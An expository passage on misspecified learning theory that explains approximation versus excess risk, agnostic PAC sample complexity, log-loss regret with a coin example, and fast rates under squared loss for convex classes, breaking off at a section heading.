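# Misspecified learning: how generalisation and regret bounds change when the true distribution lies outside the hypothesis class

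## What it means for the truth to lie outside the hypothesis class

Statistical learning theory studies how well a procedure trained on a limited number of examples will predict new ones. Such a procedure usually searches a fixed set of candidates, called the hypothesis class, such as straight lines, bell curves with an unknown centre, or neural networks of one architecture. Guarantees are easiest to prove on the assumption that one of the candidates is the exact process that produced the data, which is seldom true outside a simulation. House prices, for example, do not follow a straight line in floor area, though a line may still be close enough to be useful. When the true process lies outside the hypothesis class, the learning problem is misspecified, and a learner confined to the class can do no better than its best candidate.

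Misspecified learning is the study of how generalisation and regret bounds change when the true distribution lies outside the hypothesis class. The changes depend heavily on how predictions are scored, so we discuss scoring first.

### Loss, risk and the best available hypothesis

A loss function scores a prediction against the outcome, with higher scores for worse predictions. The usual choice in classification is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. For numerical predictions it is the squared loss, the square of the difference between prediction and outcome. Log-loss scores a probability forecast by taking minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If a forecaster gives rain a 75% probability, the log-loss is 0.29 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) if it rains and 1.39 nats if it does not.

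The risk of a predictor is its expected loss on a new example from the true distribution, P. The learner cannot compute the risk because, in the standard set-up described in *Exact Lower Bounds for the Agnostic Probably-Approximately-Correct (PAC) Machine Learning Model* (2016), the sample is the learner's only information about P. The learner can compute the empirical risk, which is the average loss on the sample. The most common learning procedure, empirical risk minimisation, outputs the hypothesis with the lowest empirical risk.

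Let Θ be the hypothesis class and Φ the data-generating class, the set of distributions that P might be. Φ contains Θ and may be larger. The best-in-class hypothesis, θ*, is the member of Θ with the lowest risk under P. The learner does not know θ* and tries to approach it. Let R* be the lowest risk that any predictor could reach, inside Θ or outside it. R* need not be zero, because some outcomes are random. For example, no predictor can call a fair coin correctly more than half the time on average.

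If the learner outputs θ̂, its total error above R* splits into two parts:

R(θ̂) − R* = approximation error + excess risk,

where

approximation error = R(θ*) − R*,

excess risk = R(θ̂) − R(θ*).

The approximation error depends only on the class and the truth, so more data does not reduce it. Excess risk depends on the sample and the learner, and normally shrinks as the sample grows. *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* (2023) credits the standard form of this split to a 1994 paper by the statistician Andrew Barron, who has worked on models that do not contain the truth.

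Papers define "excess risk" differently. Both that paper and *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) use it for the whole left-hand side, and call the learner's own contribution estimation error or estimation risk. The 2016 paper on exact lower bounds measures excess risk from the best hypothesis in the class, as in the formula above. The narrower usage suits misspecification better because it separates the error the learner can reduce from the error it cannot.

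A class with only one member needs no data, since there is nothing to choose, but that member may be far from the truth. *Sharp Structure-Agnostic Minimax Risk for Partial Linear Models* (2026) describes a class of learners with two numbers: *a*, the misspecification that may remain even with unlimited data, and *s*, the scale of the prediction error due to a finite sample. Enlarging the class tends to lower *a* and raise *s*.

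### What a guarantee promises

Most of the bounds in this field concern excess risk alone. The standard example is agnostic PAC learning, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". In the form that *Error Exponent in Agnostic PAC Learning* (2024) gives, a class is learnable if for every tolerance δ and every failure probability η there is a sample size beyond which

R(θ̂) < R(θ*) + δ

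with probability at least 1 − η, whatever the truth may be. R* appears nowhere in the definition. If the best classifier in Θ errs on 40% of cases, a learner that gets down to 41% has met a one-point tolerance, even if some classifier outside Θ makes no errors at all. "Learning succeeds" can therefore mean that the learner has approached a poor hypothesis.

In *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning*, Kearns, Schapire and Sellie (1994) named the setting "agnostic", from a root meaning "not known", because the designer of a learning algorithm may have no prior knowledge of the target. They pointed out that when the target is too complex for the class, even the best approximation "may incur significant error". The agnostic guarantee is still useful because it requires no assumptions about the target, and if the class contains a good hypothesis, the learner will find one nearly as good.

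Guarantees also depend on how the data arrive. In batch learning, the learner gets the whole training sample at once, then predicts a new example. *Universal Batch Learning Under The Misspecification Setting* (2024) studies this problem under log-loss, where the data-generating distribution belongs to a set larger than Θ. In online learning, the learner predicts each outcome in turn, then sees it and adjusts. The natural measure is regret, the learner's total loss over the sequence minus that of the best-in-class hypothesis. Regret can be averaged over sequences drawn from P (expected regret) or bounded for every sequence (worst-case regret). The batch and online measures are closely related. For example, a learner whose excess risk after t examples is about c/t accumulates an expected regret of roughly c ln n over n rounds.

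When the truth lies outside the class, the distinction between proper and improper learners matters a good deal. A proper learner must output a member of Θ, while an improper learner may output any predictor but is still compared with θ*. Kearns and colleagues allow for improper learning in their definitions by separating the "touchstone" class, used for comparison, from the class from which the learner picks its output. Their motive was computational, since a richer set of possible outputs can make the search easier. Misspecification adds a statistical motive, because some predictors outside Θ then beat θ*.

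### Three assumptions about where the data come from

Everything so far leaves Φ open, and the size of Φ decides how hard the learner's task is. The most comfortable assumption is Φ = Θ, the well-specified case. Some hypothesis in the class generated the data, θ* is that hypothesis, and the approximation error is zero. (When the hypotheses are predictors and not distributions, as in classification, the matching condition is that Θ contains a predictor whose risk is R*.)

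In the misspecified case Φ is larger than Θ. Φ is usually the set of all i.i.d. distributions, meaning that each example is drawn independently from the same distribution, which can be anything. Learning theorists call this the agnostic setting. Feder and Polyanskiy (2021), in *Sequential prediction under log-loss and misspecification*, call it the "PAC" case and remark that researchers have studied it much less than the extremes on either side of it.

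At the other extreme, the individual-sequence setting assumes no probability distribution over outcomes. The guarantee has to hold for every possible sequence, including one that an opponent chose to make the learner perform badly. Vituri and Feder (2026), in *Misspecified Universal Learning*, treat this as an edge case of misspecification in which Φ is the set of all distributions over sequences. The two descriptions agree because that set includes distributions that put all their probability on a single sequence, including the worst one.

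With Θ fixed, enlarging Φ gives the learner more possibilities to guard against, so the best achievable worst-case guarantee can only stay the same or get worse. Whether the agnostic case is closer to the well-specified or the adversarial extreme depends on the loss.

The agnostic setting still involves assumptions, although it is sometimes described as learning with none. Kearns and colleagues explicitly kept the assumption that the examples are statistically independent, and an example that Feder and Polyanskiy mention shows how much this assumption matters. Let each input x be a number between 0 and 1, and let the label be 1 exactly when x is at most some unknown cutoff. If the inputs arrive at random, the labels seen so far confine the cutoff to a narrow gap, and fewer and fewer new inputs land inside it. An opponent who chooses the inputs can place every one of them inside the gap and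 then pick whichever label the learner thought less likely. Under log-loss the learner loses at least ln 2, about 0.69 nats, in every round, while the best cutoff loses nothing. Some cutoff still fits every label, so the learner's extra loss comes entirely from giving up random inputs.

### Noise, overfitting and shift

Misspecification is easy to confuse with other problems that leave a learner with errors. Two cases illustrate the difference, both using the cutoff class again, with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1.

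In the noisy world, the true cutoff is 0.5, but each label has a 10% chance of being flipped. The best hypothesis is the cutoff 0.5, which has an error rate of 10%. No other predictor could do better, so R* is 0.1 and the approximation error is zero.

In the misspecified world, the labels have no noise. The label is 1 when x lies between 0.1 and 0.5, and 0 elsewhere. The best cutoff is again 0.5, and it errs on the 10% of inputs that fall below 0.1. Here R* is zero and the approximation error is 0.1. Adding intervals to the hypothesis class would remove all of this error, but it would not reduce the error in the noisy world.

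In the agnostic model of Kearns and colleagues, the labels are noiseless. They come from a fixed function, which may be any function at all, and misspecification means only that this function is not in the class. The learner can find this hard to distinguish from noise, because one could equally say that the cutoff 0.5 is true and that something has corrupted the labels below 0.1. *Agnostic Learning* describes the field this way, as learning with arbitrary or even adversarial noise. Such noise can do more harm than random flips, which are equally likely at every input and average out, because it can depend on the input and be concentrated where it misleads the learner most.

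Overfitting differs from misspecification in that the learner fits accidents of its sample and does worse on new examples. It increases the excess risk, and more data cures it. Suppose someone allows every possible coin, from never heads to always heads, tosses one three times, sees three heads, and concludes that heads is certain. The class contains the truth, so it isn't misspecified, but the first tail will bring an infinite log-loss. If the class had stopped at 75% heads, the same procedure would have given heads a probability of 0.75, a much safer forecast after three tosses. Restricting the class protects against overfitting but also makes misspecification more likely.

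In distribution shift, the learner is tested on examples from a different distribution from the one it trained on. Misspecification can occur without any such change, because a fixed distribution can lie outside the class. The two interact because θ* is the best hypothesis *under P*. In the misspecified world above, if inputs below 0.1 became common enough, the cutoff 0.5 would stop being the best choice, even though the rule linking inputs to labels had not changed. In the noisy world, 0.5 would remain the best cutoff under any mix of inputs.

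### A coin outside the class

Under log-loss the decomposition takes an especially clean form, by way of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. D(P‖Q) is the expected extra log-loss from predicting with Q when the data come from P:

D(P‖Q) = E_P[ log P(Y) − log Q(Y) ].

The KL divergence D(P‖Q) is never negative, and it is zero only when Q equals P. Predicting with P itself gives the lowest possible risk, R*, so the approximation error is D(P‖P_θ*), and θ* is the hypothesis with the smallest divergence from the truth. Information theorists call this hypothesis the KL projection of P onto Θ.

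Now let Θ be the coins whose probability of heads lies between 0.25 and 0.75, a class that Vituri and Feder use in their numerical experiments, and let the true coin land heads with probability 0.9. The divergence grows as the forecast moves away from 0.9, so the projection is the nearest permitted value, 0.75. The approximation error is

D(0.9‖0.75) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.75) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.25) ≈ 0.164 − 0.092 = 0.072 nats per toss.

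Someone who knew the coin's true bias would lose about 0.325 nats per toss on average, while the best member of Θ loses about 0.398. Over 100 tosses the difference adds up to about 7.2 nats, so the true coin typically gives the observed sequence about 1,400 times the probability that the 0.75 coin gives it.

Consider a proper learner that picks the member of Θ with the highest likelihood. It outputs 0.75 whenever the share of heads exceeds 75%, which for this coin happens early and then almost always holds. Its excess risk is then exactly zero, so by the theory's standard it has learned perfectly. Its expected log loss nevertheless stays 0.072 nats per toss above that of the true distribution, however many tosses it sees.

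An improper learner can do better. Laplace's rule forecasts heads with probability (heads so far + 1)/(tosses so far + 2), which can rise above 0.75. Over 100 tosses of this coin, the rule's expected loss is about 2.1 nats higher than that of forecasting with the coin's true probability, and most of the excess comes from the early tosses, when the rule has little data. The best hypothesis in Θ has an excess of 7.2 nats, so the rule's expected regret against that hypothesis is about −5 nats.

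Feder and Polyanskiy write regret under log-loss as a difference of divergences, which accounts for the sign. For n independent outcomes and a learner Q that assigns probabilities to whole sequences,

expected regret = D(Pⁿ‖Q) − n · D(P‖P_θ*),

where Pⁿ is the distribution of the n outcomes together. The first term is the cost of not knowing P. The subtracted term is n times the approximation error, and it credits the learner for the poor quality of its competition. In a well-specified problem that credit is zero and expected regret cannot be negative. Nor can it be negative for a learner whose every forecast comes from Θ, since no such forecast beats θ* on average.

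Negative regret for some distributions outside Θ does not imply that misspecification makes learning easier. A learner has to choose its method before it knows which coin it faces, and the coin might be a fair one, which belongs to Θ. Laplace's rule then has a positive expected regret of about 1.6 nats over the same 100 tosses. Because Φ contains Θ, the worst-case regret over Φ is always at least as large as the worst-case regret over Θ.

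When the truth lies outside the class, averaging forecasts from the class can sometimes recover it, depending on the shape of the class and where the truth lies relative to it. Suppose Θ held only two coins, 0.25 and 0.75, and the true coin were fair. Either hypothesis would have an expected excess log loss of 0.144 nats per toss, while the simple average of their forecasts is 0.5, which has none. If Θ were instead the full interval from 0.25 to 0.75 and the true coin were 0.9, averaging would not help, because any average of permitted forecasts is itself a permitted forecast.

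The approximation error can also be infinite. Vituri and Feder give the example of a source that uses more symbols than the hypotheses allow for. Every member of Θ then assigns probability zero to some symbol the source produces, and log-loss is infinite when that symbol occurs.

### What to ask of each setting

Bounds on excess risk usually fall as a power of the sample size n. Theorists call the rate fast when excess risk falls about as 1/n and slow when it falls about as 1/√n. With 10,000 examples, and ignoring constants, these rates give excess risks of 0.0001 and 0.01. The main question in any setting, whether the loss is 0–1, squared or logarithmic, is therefore whether moving the truth outside Θ changes the exponent. Even if the exponent stays the same, the constant factor may grow, and at a fast rate doubling the constant doubles the number of examples needed for the same accuracy.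 The achievable rate can also depend on the type of learner. In some problems a proper learner does as well as any other, but in others only a learner that may choose a predictor outside the hypothesis class can achieve the better rate.

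## Binary classification: noise, misspecification and the square-root rate

In binary classification each example is an input with a label of 0 or 1, and a hypothesis's risk under the 0–1 loss is its error rate. Let L* be the error rate of the best hypothesis in the class. Noise and misspecification can each raise L* above zero. Agnostic learning allows for both, and its worst-case guarantees improve only as 1/√n. Noise alone is enough to force this slow rate, because the standard proof that no learner can do better uses a problem in which the best possible classifier belongs to the class.

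### VC dimension and sample size

The number of examples an agnostic learner needs to get within ε of L* depends on the class through its VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension. In *Agnostic Online Learning*, Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz credit David Haussler's 1992 paper, among others, with extending VC theory from classes that contain a perfect hypothesis to the agnostic setting. Kearns and colleagues, who first presented their work that same year, focused more on which classes a computer can learn in reasonable time.

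A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of assigning 0s and 1s to them, some hypothesis in the class produces that assignment. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set the class shatters. The cutoffs of the previous section label an input 1 when it is at most some number. They can give a single input either label, but they cannot label the smaller of two inputs 0 and the larger 1, so d = 1. Intervals, which label the inputs inside them 1 and all others 0, have d = 2, because they can label two inputs in every way but cannot label three inputs 1, 0, 1 in increasing order.

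The best learners need on the order of d/ε examples in the realisable case, where some hypothesis labels every example correctly, and on the order of d/ε² in the agnostic case. Ignoring constants, with d = 10 and ε = 0.01, they need 1,000 examples in the realisable case and 100,000 in the agnostic case.

The gap arises because bad hypotheses are harder to rule out when no hypothesis is perfect. If a perfect hypothesis exists, one mistake is enough to eliminate any other, and a hypothesis with a 1% error rate has only about a 4 in 100,000 chance of making no mistakes on 1,000 examples. An agnostic learner may have to distinguish an error rate of 40% from one of 41%. Over 1,000 examples, the expected numbers of errors differ by 10, while each count has a standard deviation of about 15. Over 100,000 examples, the difference is 1,000 and the standard deviation is only about 155.

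### Why d/ε² examples are enough

The usual proof is by uniform convergence, which means that the empirical risks of all the hypotheses are close to their true risks at the same time. For a single hypothesis, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that the two differ by t or more by 2exp(−2nt²). In a class of N hypotheses, the probability that this happens to any of them is at most N times as large. Suppose no hypothesis is off by more than ε/2. Then the output θ̂ of empirical risk minimisation (ERM) satisfies

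R(θ̂) ≤ empirical risk of θ̂ + ε/2 ≤ empirical risk of θ* + ε/2 ≤ L* + ε.

The middle step holds because θ̂ has the lowest empirical risk in the class. Setting t = ε/2 and solving for n, we find that (2/ε²) ln(2N/η) examples are enough for a failure probability of η.

*The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (Zou, 2026) outlines the standard argument for infinite classes, which replaces the true risk with the error rate on a second, imaginary sample. Swapping an example between the two samples leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so one can decide each swap with a fair coin. This turns the gap between empirical and true risk into a sum of terms with random signs. The average size of the largest such sum, divided by n, is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can fit random labels. For a class of VC dimension d, it is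 at most a constant times √(d/n). Counting the labellings that the class can produce on n inputs would leave an extra logarithm in the bound. Chaining removes it by approximating each hypothesis in successively smaller steps.

This argument does not depend on how the labels arise, so ERM's excess risk is at most of order √(d/n) however badly misspecified the class is. The argument does require every hypothesis to be defined at every input. If hypotheses can be undefined at some inputs, and an undefined prediction counts as an error, ERM can fail, although Zou constructs another learner that still needs only about d/ε² examples.

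### Why fewer are not enough

Suppose there is only one input, whose label is 1 with probability either ½ + γ or ½ − γ, and the class contains one hypothesis that predicts 1 and another that predicts 0. The better hypothesis has an error rate of ½ − γ and the other has ½ + γ, so choosing the wrong one increases the error rate by 2γ. Choosing between them from n labelled examples is equivalent to working out which way a coin is biased from n tosses.

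Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, use a standard lemma about this task. If γ is below 1/5, η is at most 1/(8e), and

n < (1/(8γ²)) ln(1/(8η)),

then every rule for naming the coin fails with probability greater than η. For γ = 0.01 and η = 0.01, the limit is about 3,150 tosses. The lemma is far from tight here. Going with the majority is the best possible rule, and after 3,000 tosses it is still wrong about 14% of the time.

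The VC dimension d enters the bound through a set of d equally likely inputs that the class shatters, each labelled by its own biased coin. The labels at one input reveal nothing about the others, and each input gets only about n/d examples. If n/d is well below 1/γ², the learner gets a constant fraction of the inputs wrong, and its excess risk is of order γ. Choosing γ close to √(d/n) makes this √(d/n) up to a constant, which matches the upper bound. Devale, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) point out in *Agnostic Marginal-Nonuniform Learning* that all these hard problems share the same distribution of inputs, so a learner that knew this distribution in advance would do no better.

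The best possible classifier gives each input its more likely label. Because the class shatters the inputs, one of its hypotheses does this, so L* equals R* and the approximation error is zero. The problem is well-specified in the sense of the previous section, and noise alone produces the slow rate. The upper bound has the same order for every distribution, so once the labels can be this noisy, misspecification cannot worsen the worst-case exponent.

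### Limits on the noise

The coins in the lower bound get closer to fair as the sample grows. Researchers have studied what happens when one rules this out. Let p(x) be the probability that input x has label 1. Massart's condition, which Pascal Massart and Élodie Nédélec analysed in 2006, requires

|2p(x) − 1| ≥ m for every x,

for some fixed margin m between 0 and 1. If each label has a 10% chance of being flipped, m is 0.8. Provided the class contains the best possible classifier, the excess risk then falls as d/(mn), up to a logarithmic factor, once n exceeds about d/m². This is a fast rate even though the labels are noisy.

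Tsybakov's condition, from work by Enno Mammen and Alexandre Tsybakov in 1999 and by Tsybakov in 2004, allows some inputs to have nearly even odds as long as they are rare. The probability of drawing an input with |p(x) − ½| ≤ t must be at most a constant times t^α. For classes of finite VC dimension that contain the best possible classifier, the rate is then

n^(−(1+α)/(2+α)),

again up to logarithms. With α = 0 the condition rules nothing out and the rate is 1/√n. With α = 1 it is n^(−2/3), or about 0.002 for 10,000 examples, and as α grows it approaches 1/n.

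These results depend on the best possible classifier being in the class. Under Massart's condition, a hypothesis that disagrees with that classifier on a share D of the inputs has an error rate at least mD higher. A hypothesis with nearly the same error rate must therefore make nearly the same predictions, so the difference between their error counts varies little from sample to sample, and a modest sample is enough to tell which is better. This is a special case of the variance condition, which we discuss under squared loss. When the best possible classifier lies outside the class, two hypotheses can have almost equal error rates and still disagree on most inputs.

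### Misspecification without noise

Suppose the labels come from a fixed function f that is not in the class. This isolates the effect of misspecification, because labels without noise satisfy Massart's condition with the largest possible margin, m = 1. If f were in the class, the learner would need only about d/ε examples, so any slower rate must come from f being outside the class.

Ben-David and Urner (2014), in *The sample complexity of agnostic learning under deterministic labels*, found that the VC dimension no longer determines the sample complexity when labels are deterministic. For every d, some classes of VC dimension d need only d/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors, while others need on the order of d/ε². For some classes, an improper learner needs only about d/ε examples, but every proper learner, including ERM, needs on the order of d/ε².

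A small example separates proper from improper learners. Suppose there are two inputs, A with label 1 and B with label 0, and the class contains only "always 1" and "always 0". "Always 1" is the better hypothesis if A appears with probability ½ + γ, and "always 0" is better if A appears with probability ½ − γ. A proper learner must determine which input is more common, which is the coin problem again and takes on the order of 1/ε² examples. An improper learner can memorise the labels, so it makes no more errors once it has seen both inputs, while the best hypothesis in the class is still wrong almost half the time.

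Memorising fails when inputs rarely repeat. Suppose the hypothesis class is the cutoff class, and each of a million inputs between 0 and 1 has a fixed label, chosen by tossing a coin with a small bias γ. A sample of a few thousand will contain hardly any input twice, so these fixed labels look just like fresh coin tosses to the learner. It needs about 1/γ² examples to tell whether 1s or 0s are more common, and the labels it has memorised cover almost none of the inputs it will meet. A sufficiently irregular deterministic rule can therefore slow learning as much as noise does.

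*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) expresses the distinction through the diameter K of the class, the largest number of inputs on which two of its hypotheses disagree. The class of cutoffs on an interval has infinite diameter, while a class whose hypotheses each label a single input 1 and everything else 0 has diameter 2. The 2014 paper had already proved that learning takes at least on the order of 1/ε² examples when K is infinite.

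When K is finite the fast exponent returns. With only two hypotheses it is easy to see why. They disagree on at most K inputs, and after n examples the expected probability of drawing one of those inputs that the learner has not yet seen is at most K/(en). Memorising alone therefore succeeds with about K/ε examples, and Ben-David and Urner proved a bound of this form, up to logarithms, for every class of finite diameter. The 2026 paper lowers it, for a fixed failure probability and up to logarithms, to

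K^(1/3) d^(2/3) / ε,

and constructs classes for which no learner can improve on this. With d = 10, K = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the new bound is about 4,600 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. The old one was 100,000, the same as the general agnostic figure.

The learner behind the new bound runs ERM, then replaces its prediction with the true label on any input whose label it has memorised. ERM will probably find the best hypothesis if it is clearly better on the inputs where the candidates disagree. When the candidates are nearly tied, ERM may pick the wrong one, but the memorised labels make up for the small difference. A similar idea works online, where Ben-David and colleagues prove that the minimax expected regret is at most of order K, regardless of the number of rounds.

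For classes of infinite diameter, d can overstate the difficulty. The 1/ε² term in the known lower bound depends on how many arbitrarily large blocks of inputs the class can label independently, with every input in a block getting the same label. Cutoffs can do this for one block. The corresponding upper bound uses the lowest VC dimension reachable by changing each hypothesis at a bounded number of inputs. Whether these two quantities ever differ is an open problem.

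Everything above allows f to be any function. *Comparative Learning* (Hu and Peale, 2022) studies an intermediate setting where f belongs to a second known class, so a learner can use knowledge about f even though it competes with a different set of hypotheses.

### How the rate depends on the best error

The worst-case rate of √(d/n) is pessimistic when L* is small. A hypothesis with error rate L* makes about nL* mistakes on n examples, give or take √(nL*), so a small L* leaves less random variation to hide the differences between hypotheses. The best achievable excess risk, up to constants and for a fixed failure probability, is

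√(dL*/n) + d/n.

With d = 10 and n = 10,000, the formula gives about 0.021 when L* is 0.4, about 0.004 when L* is 0.01, and 0.001 when L* is zero. If L* is below about d/n, the class is as easy to learn as one that contains a perfect hypothesis. L* is the sum of R* and the approximation error, and a percentage point of either has the same effect on the formula. A slightly misspecified class with clean labels is therefore still easy to learn.

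Luc Devroye, László Györfi and Gábor Lugosi established the lower bound in the 1990s, but for a long time nobody knew whether any learner could attain it. ERM comes close, but Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, showed that its error can exceed the first term by a factor of √ln(1/L*), and that the same is true of every proper learner. The factor hardly matters when L* is a constant, which is why ERM counts as optimal in the ordinary agnostic analysis. Asilis, Høgsgaard and Velegkas (2025), in *On Agnostic PAC Learning in the Small Error Regime*, explain that the worst case in that analysis has a large L*, so a learner can incur extra error on easier distributions without worsening its worst-case guarantee.

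The hard class for proper learners is misspecified. Each hypothesis labels exactly d of the roughly d/L* inputs −1 and the rest +1, while the true label is +1 everywhere. A hypothesis's error rate is the total probability of the d inputs it labels −1, so a proper learner has to search for the d least likely inputs. An improper learner could predict +1 on every input and make no errors.

Hanneke and colleagues also designed an improper learner that avoids the extra factor. It searches for two hypotheses that both have nearly the lowest error rate but disagree on a noticeable share of inputs. Suppose each errs on 10% of inputs and they disagree on 6%. Exactly one is wrong whenever they disagree, so both are wrong on 7% of inputs. Their error rate on the 94% where they agree is then about 7.4%. The learner restricts attention to the inputs where they agree and repeats the search there. It then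 trains one classifier for the inputs on which every pair it found agrees and another for the rest. If no such pair exists, the good hypotheses disagree on few inputs, and ERM already performs well. The resulting excess risk bound has the right first term, but its second term is too large by a factor of ln⁵(n/d).

Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy removed that factor in August 2026 in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, using an improper learner that attains the formula for every value of L*. They start from a rule that predicts each label in a sample from all the others, average versions of it trained on successively longer stretches of the data, and use fresh examples to choose the threshold that turns the average into a 0 or a 1. A simple majority vote could double the error, which does no harm when L* is zero but could otherwise leave an error near 2L* instead of L*. The result settles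 the order of the excess risk but is not meant for calculating sample sizes. Its constant is 7 × 10⁸, so even with L* = 0 and d = 10 the guarantee is vacuous until there are several billion examples.

A learner can also escape the square root by aiming a little lower. For any λ > 0,

√(dL*/n) ≤ λL* + d/(4λn),

so the same learner has an error rate of at most (1 + λ)L* plus a term of order d/(λn). Devale and colleagues conclude that the √(d/n) barrier comes entirely from insisting on a factor of exactly 1 in front of L*. They give the example of an email filter whose best rule is wrong on 1% of messages. A guarantee of 1.1% plus a term in 1/n is more useful there than 1% plus a term in 1/√n. The trade is much less attractive for a badly misspecified class. If L* is 40%, the same 10% allowance permits an error rate of 44% however much data there is.

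### When the distribution stays fixed

In the lower bound, γ shrinks as n grows, so each sample size has its own worst distribution. In a real problem, the distribution stays fixed as the learner collects more data. The theory of universal rates describes this situation by letting the constants in the bound depend on the distribution.

For a finite class, let g be the gap between L* and the next-lowest error rate in the class. By Hoeffding's inequality, ERM chooses a hypothesis with an error rate above L* with probability at most 2N exp(−ng²/2), where N is again the number of hypotheses. This bound is useless for small samples, but it falls exponentially as n grows. With two hypotheses and γ = 0.01, the gap is 0.02, and the probability is below 0.0002 after 50,000 examples.

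Hanneke and Xu (2025), in *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning*, worked out every rate that ERM can have in this setting, and Hanneke and Moran did the same for the best possible learner. The rates for infinite classes depend on a game in which a questioner names an input, hears a label, and names the next input. The class has an infinite Littlestone tree if the questioner can keep naming inputs forever so that every possible finite sequence of labels fits some hypothesis. Cutoffs on the real line have such a tree, because the questioner can always name a point inside the remaining gap. Cutoffs on the whole numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) don't, because a single answer of 0 puts the cutoff below the input named and leaves only finitely many cutoffs. An infinite VCL tree is defined similarly, but the questioner names a batch of inputs each round, the batches grow by one input per round,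 and every pattern of labels for each batch must remain possible.

| Class | ERM | Best learner |
|---|---|---|
| Any finite class with at least three hypotheses | e^(−n) | e^(−n) |
| Cutoffs on the whole numbers | o(n^(−1/2)) | e^(−o(n)) |
| Cutoffs on the real line | o(n^(−1/2)) | o(n^(−1/2)) |
| Non-decreasing 0–1 functions of two whole numbers | arbitrarily slow | e^(−o(n)) |
| Any class with an infinite VCL tree | arbitrarily slow | arbitrarily slow |

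Here o(n^(−1/2)) means faster than 1/√n, though possibly only slightly, and e^(−o(n)) means slightly slower than exponential. The fourth class has infinite VC dimension, so no learner has a guarantee that holds uniformly over all distributions, yet on each fixed distribution the best learner improves almost exponentially.

Hanneke and Moran treat misspecified distributions as the easy ones. Some learning algorithms approach R*, the lowest error rate of any classifier, on every distribution. If R* is below L*, the error rate of the best hypothesis θ* in the class, such an algorithm eventually beats θ* and its excess risk becomes negative. The hard distributions are those for which the class can match R*. Only improper learners can beat θ*, and the time such an algorithm takes to do so depends on the distribution and can be arbitrarily long.

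The gains over the 1/√n rate also depend on fixing how the labels are generated. Devale and colleagues let the constants depend on the distribution of inputs but not on the labels, as when a company already has an archive of messages and later decides what to predict about them. The rate is then 1/√n again, even for a class of two hypotheses.

### Computational cost

These bounds cover the number of examples needed but not computing time, which can be the more serious obstacle. When some halfspace (a rule that splits the inputs with a flat boundary) labels every example correctly, linear programming finds one quickly. *Agnostic learning* of halfspaces is far harder. *Agnostic learnability of halfspaces via logistic loss* cites work showing that, with no assumption about the distribution of inputs, even doing slightly better than guessing is computationally hard. Kearns and colleagues had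 already proved hardness results for the most direct agnostic version of PAC learning, and had used dynamic programming to solve some problems efficiently. Most later algorithms assume something about the inputs, and many settle for a weaker target than L* + ε. For example, the halfspace paper's algorithm runs logistic regression followed by a perceptron, a simple procedure that adjusts the boundary after mistakes, and guarantees an error rate of order L* ln(1/L*) + ε.

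## Squared loss: convex classes, non-convex classes and the variance condition

Under the 0–1 loss, noise alone forces the 1/√n rate, but squared loss can give a fast rate however large the noise is. Suppose a learner predicts a noisy number Y with a constant and may choose any constant. The best choice is the mean of Y, and the average of n observations has an expected excess risk of Var(Y)/n. Misspecification does not slow this learner either. If Y has no noise but equals +1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half, the best constant is 0, with an approximation error of 1. The sample average then has an expected excess risk of 1/n, the same as if a fair coin toss set Y to +1 or −1.

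If the learner had to choose between the constants +1 and −1, the rate would slow to 1/√n, because that class is not convex. A class is convex if, whenever it contains f and h, it also contains every weighted average (1 − t)f + th with t between 0 and 1. The set of all constants is convex, and so is the set of linear functions whose coefficients lie between fixed limits. A finite class with two or more functions is not convex, and the set of neural networks with a fixed number of units is generally not convex either.

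### Why convexity gives a fast rate

Assume that all outcomes and predictions lie between −1 and 1. Let g(x) be the mean of Y at input x, and write ‖f − h‖² for the expected squared difference between f(X) and h(X). The risk of any predictor is R(f) = R* + ‖f − g‖², because the noise around g adds the same amount to every risk. The best-in-class hypothesis θ*, which we write here as a function f*, is therefore the member of the class closest to g, and the approximation error is ‖f* − g‖². Expanding the square gives

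R(f) − R(f*) = ‖f − f*‖² + 2E[(f − f*)(f* − g)].

Now take a small step t from f* towards f. In a convex class the new function f* + t(f − f*) is also a member, so its risk is at least R(f*):

0 ≤ t²‖f − f*‖² + 2t E[(f − f*)(f* − g)].

Dividing by t and letting t shrink to zero, we find that the expectation cannot be negative. This is the projection inequality, and with it the expansion becomes

R(f) − R(f*) ≥ ‖f − f*‖².

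A hypothesis with nearly the best risk must therefore make nearly the same predictions as f*, even if both are far from g.

The next step concerns the loss difference on a single example, D = (Y − f)² − (Y − f*)², which factors into (f* − f)(2Y − f − f*). The second factor is never larger than 4 in size, so

E[D²] ≤ 16‖f − f*‖² ≤ 16(R(f) − R(f*)).

The variance of the loss difference therefore shrinks along with its mean. If f has excess risk r, the average of D over n examples has mean r and a standard deviation of at most 4√(r/n). ERM can choose f over f* only if this average is zero or less. With n = 10,000 and r = 0.04, the average would have to fall at least five standard deviations below its mean. Bernstein's inequality, which is similar to Hoeffding's but uses the variance, shows that the probability of an average of zero or less is below exp(−nr/38). With N competing functions, the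 excess risk of ERM is then at most about 38 ln(N/q)/n with probability 1 − q. For an infinite class, the same argument can be applied to a fine grid of functions.

In *The importance of convexity in learning with squared loss* (1998), Lee, Bartlett and Williamson proved that about 1/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough for any convex class of finite pseudodimension (the counterpart of VC dimension for real-valued functions). The derivation places no restriction on g, so the rate is the same however badly misspecified the class is, but the constant can grow because 2Y − f − f* includes the gap between g and f*. In the example of +1 and −1 on two halves of the inputs, this gap accounts for all of the variance.

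### Two constants

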